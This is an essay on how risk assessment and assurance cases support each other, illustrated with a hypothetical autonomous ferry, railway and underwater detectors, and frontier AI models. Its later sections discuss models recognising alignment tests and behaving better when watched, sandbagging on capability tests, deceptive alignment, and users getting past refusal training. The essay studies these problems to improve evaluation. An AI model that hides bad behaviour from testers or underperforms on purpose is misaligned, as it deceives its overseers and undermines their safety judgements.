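This result follows from the expert's beliefs, even though it looks like an error. The expert thought the software almost certainly contained some small fault, so verification against a correct specification should nearly always have failed. The model also makes the conservative assumption that software always passes against a wrong specification. The pass therefore raises the expert's probability that the specification is wrong from about 0.04% to 3.7%. The expert also believes that if the specification is wrong, the oracle is almost certainly wrong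 too, so the 10,006 clean tests lose much of their value as evidence.

Testing alone can have a similar effect. In another example, 17,921 tests without a failure reduce confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because the expert begins to wonder whether the oracle can recognise a failure at all.

Littlewood and Wright found these cases by searching for them numerically, and they suspect that some of the beliefs involved are unrealistic. They leave open whether experts judging real systems would ever be in this position. Their model is also very simple, with only two kinds of evidence and tests that perfectly represent operating conditions. The firmer result is that nobody can tell how much a second leg adds without knowing which doubts it shares with the first. A city that treats its risk assessment and its assurance case as two separate reasons to trust the ferry should ask which doubts they share.

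### The charge of confirmation bias

People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and critics argue that safety cases encourage this habit because the writer starts with the conclusion. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, complained that military safety cases set out to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of examining why it might not be. He thought they tended to become self-fulfilling prophecies. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

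Haddon-Cave still regards safety cases as invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases" to remind their writers that the job is to manage risk, not to assume safety. He also endorsed a suggestion from two researchers at the University of York that the main claim should be that "the risks are controlled", and that the case should openly state which areas need more work. These changes are sensible, but a team that already believed its aircraft was safe could still write a bad Risk Case.

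Another reply is to make people search for defeaters, the specific doubts that could undermine an argument. *Assurance 2.0* compares this with the search for hazards in a critical system. On the Nimrod, a reviewer might have asked whether an aircraft with a rare but fatal fault would also be likely to go 30 years without a disaster.

The people searching for defeaters can also be biased. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that without a systematic process, confirmation bias and differences in reviewers' expertise can make the search superficial. Some organisations search once, while others return repeatedly to the riskiest areas. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard format for recording each defeater and the reasoning about it. In two case studies, the cards exposed hidden assumptions and gaps in reasoning. This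 is encouraging, but the researchers were demonstrating their own method, and the case studies don't establish that teams who use it have fewer accidents.

The most familiar remedy is an independent reviewer. The Nimrod nominally had one in QinetiQ, a separate organisation, but QinetiQ relied on BAE's account of BAE's work. On the 737 MAX, the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, according to the House committee. A reviewer needs independent information as well as a separate employer. On the Nimrod, the crews and engineers at its home base, who knew the aircraft best, could have provided that information. Haddon-Cave found that none of them had helped to write the safety case and very few knew it existed.

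Auditors can also check the wrong thing. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector who complained to Lord Cullen's inquiry into a fatal train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London that audits tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom checked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Senior executives told the same inquiry that they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions were. This testimony is about the best direct support available for this remedy, since the evidence on expert review is limited.

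Comparing predictions with actual outcomes has better support. At the chemical plants in Rae and colleagues' review, this comparison exposed hazards that the analysts had missed. The writers of a safety case can't arrange incidents to suit their argument, although they can still explain them away.

People also have to act on the comparison. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a change to the software there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It allowed the aircraft to keep flying, with instructions to pilots, while Boeing worked on a correction. The second crash happened about three months after that estimate. At a hearing in 2019, House committee chairman Peter DeFazio said that the calculation assumed 99 crews in 100 would react correctly within ten seconds. The FAA had used the first crash to revise its estimate, but the new estimate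 still depended on an optimistic assumption about pilots.

Waiting for a rare accident is a slow and harmful way to test an estimate of how often it happens. The ferry's operator can learn sooner by counting missed kayaks. The risk assessment allows 0.02 misses a year, so if it is right, the chance of any miss in the first year is just 2%. A single miss would be a good reason to reopen the assessment, probably before anyone got hurt.

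However, the ferry's own log can't record a kayak that its detector missed. A year with no recorded misses could mean that the detector is excellent or that nobody could have noticed its mistakes, which is Littlewood and Wright's problem with the oracle again. The operator needs a separate record of the kayaks, perhaps made by someone who watches video from a camera on the quay without knowing what the ferry reported.

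## What changes when the system learns from data and is updated after release?

Programmers wrote the ferry's braking software, so they can name the requirement behind each part of it. The ferry recognises kayaks with a neural network, which has no hand-written rules for the task. A training program adjusted the numbers in the network until it gave mostly correct answers on example pictures, and the operator will probably want to retrain it after the first summer. Engineers therefore have less information both for estimating the risk and for arguing that the estimate is right.

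### Inputs that become hard to support

The detector has a clear requirement to report a kayak from 50 metres away, but no detailed requirements connect that requirement to the numbers in the network. Heidy Khlaaf explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Engineers could check every line of the training program and still not know whether the network recognises kayaks by their hulls or by the splash of a paddle. If it relies on splashes, it may miss a paddler who has stopped to rest.

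The network's failures are systematic but look random. If it misses a grey kayak in front of a grey quay, it will miss that kayak every time it processes the same image. The operator sees only occasional, unpredictable misses, because the kayaks, the light and the background keep changing.

Test data may also differ from what the system meets in use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, note that developers normally collect balanced data so that a network performs well in every category, even if some categories are much rarer in use. The ferry could have the opposite problem if nearly all of its test pictures show daylight.

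Finally, people adapt to the system. Paddlers who have watched the ferry stop for them all summer may start crossing closer to its bow, so an earlier estimate of how many get clear could become wrong. DNV's *AssuranceOps*, an article on keeping assurance up to date, mentions a similar hazard on board autonomous ships, where operators may come to rely on automation in unsafe ways.

### Does a learned component have a failure rate?

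In a 2023 paper for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf objects to treating an AI component like a valve, whose random failures engineers can count. A measured failure rate doesn't help engineers find design faults, and it leaves out accidents in which nothing breaks. She therefore considers fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis unsuitable for AI-based systems.

She would instead assess the whole system within an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which it is designed to work safely. The idea comes from automated driving, where an ODD might include motorways in clear weather but exclude city streets. The ferry's ODD might be this harbour in daylight and moderate wind.

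For AI in general, Khlaaf proposes describing the ODD under five headings: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where a hazard arises, protected characteristics such as race or age, and the assets at stake. Assessors then look for hazards in each combination. One of her examples is a skin cancer classifier that is more likely to miss cancers in patients with darker skin because its training data did not properly represent them. An average failure rate could hide this hazard if most of the test patients had light skin.

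Her method still needs probabilities because assessors rank each hazard by likelihood and severity. She leaves the problem of estimating likelihood to future research.

Dong and colleagues try to estimate it, using an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input will occur in use. If $Op(x)$ is the profile and $I(x)$ is 1 when the network misclassifies input $x$ and 0 otherwise, the probability of misclassifying the next input is

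$$\lambda = \int I(x)\,Op(x)\,dx$$

In practice, they divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate the chance of an error in each cell, and weight it by how often inputs fall there. The ferry can be a crude example with only two cells, daylight and dusk. With the earlier miss rates for each, and a fifth of the encounters at dusk, the overall miss rate is

$$0.8 \times 0.0001 + 0.2 \times 0.01 = 0.0021$$

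That is about one kayak in 480. If only 1% of the test pictures showed dusk, the same detector would appear to miss one in 5,000.

A learned component can therefore have a meaningful failure rate, but only for a particular use, so the ferry's engineers can't copy the rate from a supplier's data sheet as they might for a valve. Khlaaf agrees with Dong and colleagues on this more than it seems, because an ODD and a profile both describe the use. The ODD determines whether the ferry may sail at dusk, and the profile shows how many kayaks it would meet then. Khlaaf is also right that the rate alone doesn't explain the misses, so someone has to examine the images to find out why they happened.

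### How far the estimate can be trusted

Dong and colleagues first tested their method on artificial data, using points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The chance of an error was 0.30% when all cells counted equally and 0.49% when they were weighted by the profile. The weighted figure was higher because errors tended to occur near the boundary between two classes, where the points were also concentrated.

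For photographs, they also checked whether small disturbances to the pixels changed the network's answer. They compared two networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures, one trained normally and the other trained on deliberately disturbed pictures.

| Training | Error on ordinary test pictures | Estimated error with disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| With disturbed pictures | 16.3% | 9.7% |

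The two measures rank the networks in opposite order. To choose between them, an engineer needs to know what disturbances the camera will produce, but the method assumes that every small disturbance within a cell is equally likely. In a later trial with a small wheeled robot that recognised traffic signs, training on disturbed pictures reduced ordinary accuracy so much that it may have made the robot less reliable.

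Where a cell contains no labelled data, Dong and colleagues treat the network's most common answer there as correct. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. If the network consistently mistakes a certain kind of kayak for a wave, the method could count those mistakes as correct, and the estimate would then depend on the reliability it is supposed to measure.

### A freight train with no driver

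Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4*, use a risk calculation to get from a hazard to a numerical target. GoA 4 is the highest grade of railway automation, with no driver or other staff on board. The hazard is that the train's detection system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. They set the tolerable rate at $10^{-7}$ an hour (SIL 3), partly because a freight train carries fewer people than a passenger train.

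Their design starts with a module that has two channels, each with its own camera. One channel analyses its pictures with a neural network, and the other uses conventional image-processing software. The module reports an obstacle if either channel does. Their fault tree shows that the module can miss an obstacle in two main ways. It can mishandle a disagreement between the channels, or both channels can fail together.

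They assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, based on published reports that put the best achievable figure at about 2%. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same obstacle with probability $0.04^2 = 0.0016$. They also assume that the train meets an obstacle, or conditions that badly degrade the pictures, twice a day. One module would then fail dangerously at a rate of

$$\frac{2}{24} \times 0.0016 = 1.3 \times 10^{-4} \text{ an hour}$$

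Gleirscher and colleagues print $6 \times 10^{-5}$ for this step, which doesn't match their inputs, but either figure is hundreds of times above the target. They therefore use three modules and make the train brake unless all three report a clear track:

$$\frac{2}{24} \times 0.0016^3 = 3.4 \times 10^{-10} \text{ an hour}$$

This is almost 300 times better than the target, even though each channel misses one obstacle in 25. Nearly all the improvement comes from assuming that the six channels fail independently. If just two obstacles in a million were invisible to all six, perhaps because they were the same colour as the track bed, those obstacles alone would give a rate of $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$ an hour and exceed the target.

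Gleirscher and colleagues propose checking independence by finding the pixels each channel relied on and testing statistically whether the sets for two channels are related. This could expose two channels that work in much the same way, but it is much less useful for ruling out a very rare shared weakness. Showing directly, with 95% confidence, that the six channels share a miss in fewer than about one in a million encounters with obstacles would take roughly 2.5 million independent encounters without a shared miss.

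They also propose a test for kinds of obstacle that the network doesn't recognise. They would first group the pictures that it calls obstacles, so that any picture could change gradually into any other in its group without the network changing its answer. They would then draw random obstacle pictures from a large database and check whether any fall outside every group. If an unrecognised kind makes up one picture in 1,000, 3,000 draws have a 95% chance of including it. The method can't find an obstacle that is missing from the database, such as a wind turbine blade that has fallen off a lorry.

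Gleirscher and colleagues describe these tests but report no results. A network with a 4% miss rate would miss about 120 of those 3,000 pictures, and its developers would have to retrain it. The calculation shows that the design could meet the target if its assumptions hold, and the tests would have to provide evidence that they do.

Gleirscher and colleagues explain that the European railway standard accepts redundancy as a defence against random hardware faults but does not cover failures from imperfect learning. They therefore rely on UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that requires a safety case. They also limit the train's ODD to speeds of up to 120 kilometres an hour, because nobody had published reliable failure figures for camera-based detection on faster trains.

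### An underwater vehicle with no target

Dong and colleagues developed a different example through to test results and a safety argument: an autonomous underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipelines and wind farm cables. They asked what would happen if each item of data passed between the vehicle's parts were late, wrong or missing. If the detector wrongly identifies an object, the vehicle may plan a bad route, come too close to the equipment and hit it. They turned this chain of events into a branch of a fault tree whose top event is the loss of a safe distance.

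Engineers can also use a fault tree from the top down. If people agree on a tolerable chance of losing the safe distance, engineers can divide it among the parts and work out how reliable the detector must be. Dong and colleagues would base the tolerable chance on how often human divers and remote operators make such mistakes, but there was little data on this, so the detector had no numerical target.

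They tested it using a simulated tank with six kinds of object, including a pipe, an oil barrel and a docking cage. Their safety argument begins with the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe, which they replace with the claim that it meets all its safety requirements. A side claim, supported by the hazard analysis, is that meeting those requirements makes the vehicle safe enough. Another side claim covers the fault tree that turns requirements for the vehicle into requirements for its parts. The lowest-level claim is about the detector's chance of misclassification. The tests support this claim, as do reasons to trust each step of the estimate.

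In this argument, risk assessment determines what the engineers must prove about the detector, and assurance covers whether the assessment was adequate. But the argument is incomplete because Dong and colleagues developed it only for classification, not for whether the detector locates objects correctly, reports them in time or keeps track of them. The train has a target but no test results, and the vehicle's test results can't be compared with a target because none was set, so neither example shows that a real system with a learned detector is safe enough.

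### How much credit to give the AI

Engineers can avoid some of these difficulties by relying less on the learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that testing alone can't provide very high confidence, which requires a thorough understanding of how a component works. They consider such understanding infeasible for current machine learning, so they would surround the AI with simpler systems that check its behaviour and step in when it goes wrong. Engineers used similar methods to include commercial software of uncertain quality in critical systems.

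This "dependability" view contrasts with a "trustworthiness" view, in which developers try to assure the AI itself through careful training, testing and built-in restrictions. The two views differ in how much the safety argument relies on the AI, which can range from not at all to fully.

The freight train shows what is at stake. Suppose its engineers gave no credit to the three neural networks and relied only on the conventional channels. Even if these failed independently, the calculated rate would be

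$$\frac{2}{24} \times 0.04^3 = 5.3 \times 10^{-6} \text{ an hour}$$

This is about 50 times above the target. The design needs credit for the networks, so its engineers still have to assure them.

On the ferry, a guard might be a simple radar that stops the boat for anything solid ahead. If it caught 99 of every 100 kayaks that the cameras missed, the cameras could miss one in 100 and the ferry would still meet the overall limit of one in 10,000. Engineers could demonstrate a miss rate of one in 100 far more easily, since about 300 trials without a miss would give 95% confidence. But they would need to test the radar on kayaks that the cameras miss, because those may also be the hardest for radar to find.

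A low plastic kayak can look much like a wave on radar, and a guard that can tell them apart might need machine learning too. Bloomfield and Rushby recognise that many guards need AI to perceive their surroundings, and conclude that engineers need both views. They suggest different kinds of perception and several layers of protection, with conventional guards at the end where possible. This seems the better default for the ferry because the engineers can justify a modest claim about each layer, but it gives the shore crew more equipment to understand and more alarms to answer.

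### The people around the system

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, argue that risk formulas leave out how well an AI system fits the people and organisation around it. They add a factor for this to Kaplan and Garrick's list of scenarios, likelihoods and consequences:

$$R = STA \times \{(s_i, f_i, c_i)\}$$

$STA$ stands for socio-technical alignment. It is below 1 when the AI is understandable, the operators are well trained and the organisation puts safety first. It can be as high as 2 when the AI, the operators and the organisation are poorly matched.

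Flehmig and colleagues use the example of a system for fuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI model predicts whether leaking hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, so that operators can act before an automatic emergency shutdown. They compare a basic design with one that also monitors the AI and checks its input data. Operators may respond worse with the second design if they don't understand the monitor or if it contradicts the AI. A conventional assessment would probably still count the extra parts as reducing risk.

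As an invented example, suppose the basic system warns of 95% of dangerous leaks and operators act in time on 90% of the warnings. They prevent 86% of the dangerous leaks from reaching the automatic shutdown. The improved system warns of 99%, but frequent false alarms mean that operators act in time on only 80% of the warnings. They now prevent 79%, even though the system warns of more dangerous leaks.

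This example needs no new variable, because the operators' response is already one of the probabilities. Flehmig and colleagues accept that the traditional formula can include such factors, but they reasonably worry that analysts will overlook them. A single multiplier is a poor way to prevent that. They haven't specified how to calculate it, and its upper limit of 2 is arbitrary, since the paddlers' behaviour alone could raise the ferry's collision rate tenfold. Analysts would do better to include people's behaviour in each scenario and test their assumptions about it with real operators. Flehmig and colleagues also say that their case study is not enough to validate their formula.

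### What a change invalidates

Even if the ferry's risk assessment and assurance case are sound when it enters service, either may be out of date by the following summer. Different events affect different parts of them.

| Event | In the risk assessment | In the assurance case | What may still hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the detector | The miss rate, and the collision rate based on it | The trial results, and the claim that the ferry uses the software from the trials | The kayak count, the stopping distance and most of the hazard list |
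| The ferry moves to another harbour | The kayak count, the paddlers' behaviour and perhaps the hazard list, if people swim there | The side claim that the trials resemble service | The software records, and the brake tests if load and currents are similar |
| The ferry misses a kayak | The estimate of 0.02 misses a year | The claim about the miss rate, and possibly a side claim | Whatever does not depend on the cause of the miss |

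The first row is the difficult one for machine learning. When programmers correct a line of ordinary software, they can often work out which functions the change affects. Retraining can change every number in a network, so engineers can't assume that a detector that is better on average is better in every condition. A new detector that handles dusk better may be worse at recognising yellow kayaks in sunshine.

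The engineers may be able to reuse the old test pictures, provided they haven't trained the network on them. Even then, repeated use weakens the test. If they try ten detectors that each miss one kayak in 10,000, and the detectors' errors are unrelated, there is a 40% chance that at least one completes 30,000 trials without a miss. If they then choose a detector because it had no misses, its clean record is much weaker evidence than it appears. The engineers should record the failed attempts and test the chosen detector on new pictures.

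Nobody can decide which evidence to discard after an incident until they know what caused it. If a gull had cracked the lens, the evidence about the network might still be valid, but the hazard list would need to cover camera damage better. If the kayak was an unfamiliar shape, the problem could be in the training data, the operational design domain (ODD) or both.

Contracts like those of McGeorge and Glomsrud can keep most of the work within the detector's module. The engineers still have to show that the retrained detector meets its contract and check that the contract covers everything the route planner depends on. If they tuned the planner to the old detector's behavior, it might perform badly with the new one.

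### Watching the assumptions

Engineers can attach some assumptions to measurements and check them while the system runs. A dynamic assurance case also links the argument to operating data, so people can see which claims have lost support when the data change. Dong and colleagues suggest using one to update the operational profile as new inputs arrive, with a statistical alarm for sudden shifts. They propose this as future work and did not include it in their trials.

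Some assumptions are much easier to monitor than others. A camera on the quay could show within a month or two that kayak traffic had doubled. But if the detector's miss rate rose tenfold, to one in 1,000, the operator would wait about five years on average for the first miss. Instead of waiting for misses, the operator would do better to log how far away each kayak is when the detector first reports it. If the typical distance fell from 90 metres to 65, the engineers would have a warning while the detector was still reporting nearly every kayak before it reached the 50-metre limit.

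Software can also estimate the risk of the current situation and respond to it. The ferry could slow down when the light fades, so that it needs less distance to stop. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Vehicles of Higher Automation Levels by Deep Learning* (2018), an early attempt in road vehicles, trained a neural network to estimate the risk of traffic situations and reported an accuracy of about 73%. Such a network would need its own assurance before anyone let it decide when a car can drive faster. For the ferry, a light meter and a fixed speed limit would be much easier to justify.

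DNV wants to make such checks part of normal software development. Machine-learning teams already automate training, testing, release and monitoring. Under AssuranceOps, events such as a new model, new data or a detected problem would also trigger a review of the risks and the assurance case. For each change, the team would determine which evidence is still valid and which tests it must repeat. For a ship's vision system, the triggers could include a worn camera or a new port with unfamiliar objects.

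DNV (2026) argues that one-time assurance is insufficient because AI does not behave as a fixed component, and calls for monitoring, fresh evidence and repeated risk assessment throughout the system's life. Its position paper places this work within a broader framework that covers the AI component, the whole system, its surroundings and its governance. According to Operations Engineer's *trustworthy and responsible ai*, DNV's recommended practice explains how to model the effect of uncertainty about components on claims about the system. DNV presents the position paper as its view of possible solutions, and neither its summary of the paper nor the AssuranceOps article reports results from a system that used the approach.

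In 2023 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, described how it applies related ideas to its own vehicles through a credibility assessment of its safety case. Reviewers work from the top down, asking whether the argument and its criteria are sufficient, and from the bottom up, asking whether the evidence is credible. Waymo published the approach without the complete case, so outsiders can see what reviewers are supposed to ask but can't check their answers.

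## How do the two support each other for frontier AI models?

The ferry has one job in one harbour, but a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, might write software for one customer, advise a chemist for another and run experiments for its own developer. Nobody can write a useful operational design domain that covers all these uses. Developers therefore usually start from a few ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe and ask whether this particular model could do so.

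### From a threat to a published verdict

The process begins with a threat scenario, which serves as the hazard. For example, someone with little training might ask a model for help making a biological weapon. The developer tests whether the model can give useful help. If it might, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, and judges how much risk remains. The developer may publish that judgement in a risk report or safety case, which an outside organisation may review.

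| Step | Evidence it supplies | Confidence it needs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | A list of harms to test for | The list omits no serious harm |
| Capability tests | What the model managed to do | The model did its best, and the testers knew how to get the best out of it |
| Safeguards | The share of attempts they stopped in trials | They are switched on wherever people use the model, and real attackers resemble the testers |
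| Risk judgement | A verdict on the remaining risk | The earlier steps are sound, and together they justify the verdict |
| Published report | Claims that outsiders can examine | Nothing the developer left out would change the verdict |
| Outside review | A second opinion | The reviewer saw the important evidence and was free to disagree |

A problem of the kind covered in the safeguards row came to light in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in August that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Better test results for the filters would not have exposed the problem, because somebody had to check where the filters were running. The case resembles Rae and colleagues' example of a hazard report that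 relied on an abandoned safeguard.

### Anthropic's August report

The disclosure was part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers threats from misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's argument about misalignment is close to an assurance case, with eight numbered claims and many subclaims.

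Anthropic claims that severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. It supports this with experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It also claims that if such misalignment did exist, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The risk depends on both likelihoods. To use invented numbers, if "very unlikely" meant 1% and the safeguards failed four times in ten, the chance of a catastrophe by this route would be 0.4%. A reader who took "very unlikely" to mean 5% would get 2%.

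The seventh claim, that the threat modelling is sufficient, is an important side claim because the other claims would not establish low overall risk if Anthropic had missed a major route to harm. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. This review may raise useful objections, but a misaligned model would be a poor judge of whether models like it are misaligned.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic thus used evidence from operation to correct an estimate that had rested on earlier arguments. The report also covered a model that Anthropic did not plan to release, since a model can cause harm even when only the company's own staff use it.

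### How fast is the research going?

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for automated research, in which AI speeds up the development of more AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold as two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that AI is plausibly the cause, rather than, say, more computing power.

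In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. The confidential version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's Risk Report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. It calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration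 of 1.97, which the public wording, "less than two", had understated. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR based this on far more than the report. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. The data included training metrics, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one, according to METR, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to test the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's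 records of what they could do.

The benchmark scores gave several answers, depending on the analysis.

| Basis | Progress compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's judgement from all its evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

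A best estimate of 1.9 is weak evidence that the true factor is below 2. If we treat 1.9 as the median of a log-normal distribution and use the upper end of the interval to set the spread, there is about a 40% chance that the true factor is above 2. This calculation does not include uncertainty about which analysis to use.

The size of the increase also depends on the baseline. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. METR compared recent progress with the average for the whole earlier period, while the threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate. If that rate was 20% above METR's average, 1.9 times the average is only about 1.6 times the fastest sustained rate. Determining whether Anthropic crossed the threshold therefore requires assurance about the old data as well as the new.

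METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. It gave very little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait a week for the result.

### What readers could not check

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to say where redactions mattered and could freely share its main conclusions about risk.

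This gives the public limited grounds for confidence. Readers can check the benchmark analysis, but for much of the rest they have to trust METR's competence and independence, an arrangement METR itself thought was far from ideal. The redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer might have read it differently. One remedy would be to let a second organisation see the same evidence and form its own view before reading METR's. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the company plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

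METR's other reviews in 2026 had much narrower access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days, and Anthropic had the chance to edit the summary. These reviews justify very different amounts of confidence, even though all of them might be called "external review".

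The finding about acceleration left the verdict of low risk in place but shortens the time for which that verdict is useful. At double speed, the six months between Anthropic's February and August reports bring as much progress as a year used to, so an assessment of July's models is a less reliable guide to the models that staff are using by Christmas. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this more on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models than on what it had observed from current ones.

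A conclusion can also be right when the argument for it is poor. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed in its May review, but found that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not establish this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

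METR accepted the verdict because of evidence beyond Anthropic's, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed, which readers could not have learned from the rating alone. Judging the evidence separately from the verdict also meant that METR could tell Anthropic how to improve the survey before a more capable model made the answer less obvious.

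### When a model suspects a test

Most of this evidence comes from tests, and a model that recognises a test might behave better than it would elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

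Suppose testers give a model 1,000 chances to do something harmful and it never does. If all the runs are informative and independent, the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.3%. Now suppose that the model would behave well whenever it suspected a test. Only the other 4% of the runs, about 40, reveal anything about its behaviour when it suspects nothing. The upper limit on the harmful rate becomes

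$$1 - 0.05^{1/40} \approx 7\%$$

That is more than twenty times higher, from the same clean record. Bringing it down with more tests of the same kind would take many runs, since only one in 25 counts.

This is a worst case, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave as it would have anyway. The 96% figure doesn't show how often suspicion changes what a model does. The clean record doesn't show this either, because a well-behaved model and a model that hides its bad behaviour from testers would both produce it. In the terms of Assurance 2.0, the evidence barely distinguishes the claim from its opposite. Bad results are still informative, because a model's attempts to deceive people are good evidence of a problem even when it suspects that they are watching.

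Tests of ability have a similar weakness, because a model could deliberately do badly on them, which researchers call sandbagging. In its August report, Anthropic lists among the limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that they may have stronger hidden abilities. Both are undercutting defeaters that affect several claims at once. For instance, much of the experience with earlier models could come from tests that those models recognised, so it may not be a separate line of support.

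Developers can reduce their dependence on tests by monitoring a model during real work, where its inputs are less likely to look like a test. Anthropic describes several kinds of internal monitoring in its report. The monitors then need assurance too, as the ferry's log of misses did.

### Have frontier safety cases drifted from safety engineering?

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) think the problems start before any tests are run. They examine what they call alignment safety cases, which AI safety researchers have proposed for frontier models since 2024. The two most influential proposals, by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues, justify safety cases partly by their record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues argue that this record is relevant only if developers adopt the methods behind it, and they find that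 developers have mostly adopted the name and the general idea.

Their main complaint is that a typical alignment safety case starts too late. The developer finishes a model, tests it and argues that people can safely use it because the tests found nothing dangerous. The case for certifying an aircraft engine includes tests, such as firing birds into the engine, but it also depends on decisions that the designers made years before the first test. For a frontier model, such decisions might include removing dangerous material from the training data, or rejecting a design that would make the model's reasoning harder to read.

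Feakins and colleagues also find hazards badly defined in the framework by Clymer and colleagues, which covers only catastrophes with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They ask whether a model with the wrong goal becomes a hazard only once the expected damage reaches that level, and who decides. In ordinary safety engineering, the wrong goal is a hazard from the start, and the risk assessment then determines how much it matters.

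Some faults are in the arguments themselves. One published outline attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without the side claim needed to connect them. Wolny and colleagues found the same gap in European law.

As an alternative, Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case with the top claim that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The case covers two hazardous events. The model could help someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it could be deceptively aligned, appearing to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, each with its own evidence.

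The accompanying risk assessment for weapons shows how this works:

1. The model's ability comes from its training data, which is too large for developers to remove every relevant passage.
2. Developers therefore train the model on human ratings to refuse dangerous requests. This is imperfect, and users can sometimes get around it.
3. To reduce the remaining risk, developers also train the model to reason about safety rules before it answers.
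4. A named person, the risk owner, decides whether to accept what is left, including side effects. Training on human ratings can make a model flatter its users, for example.

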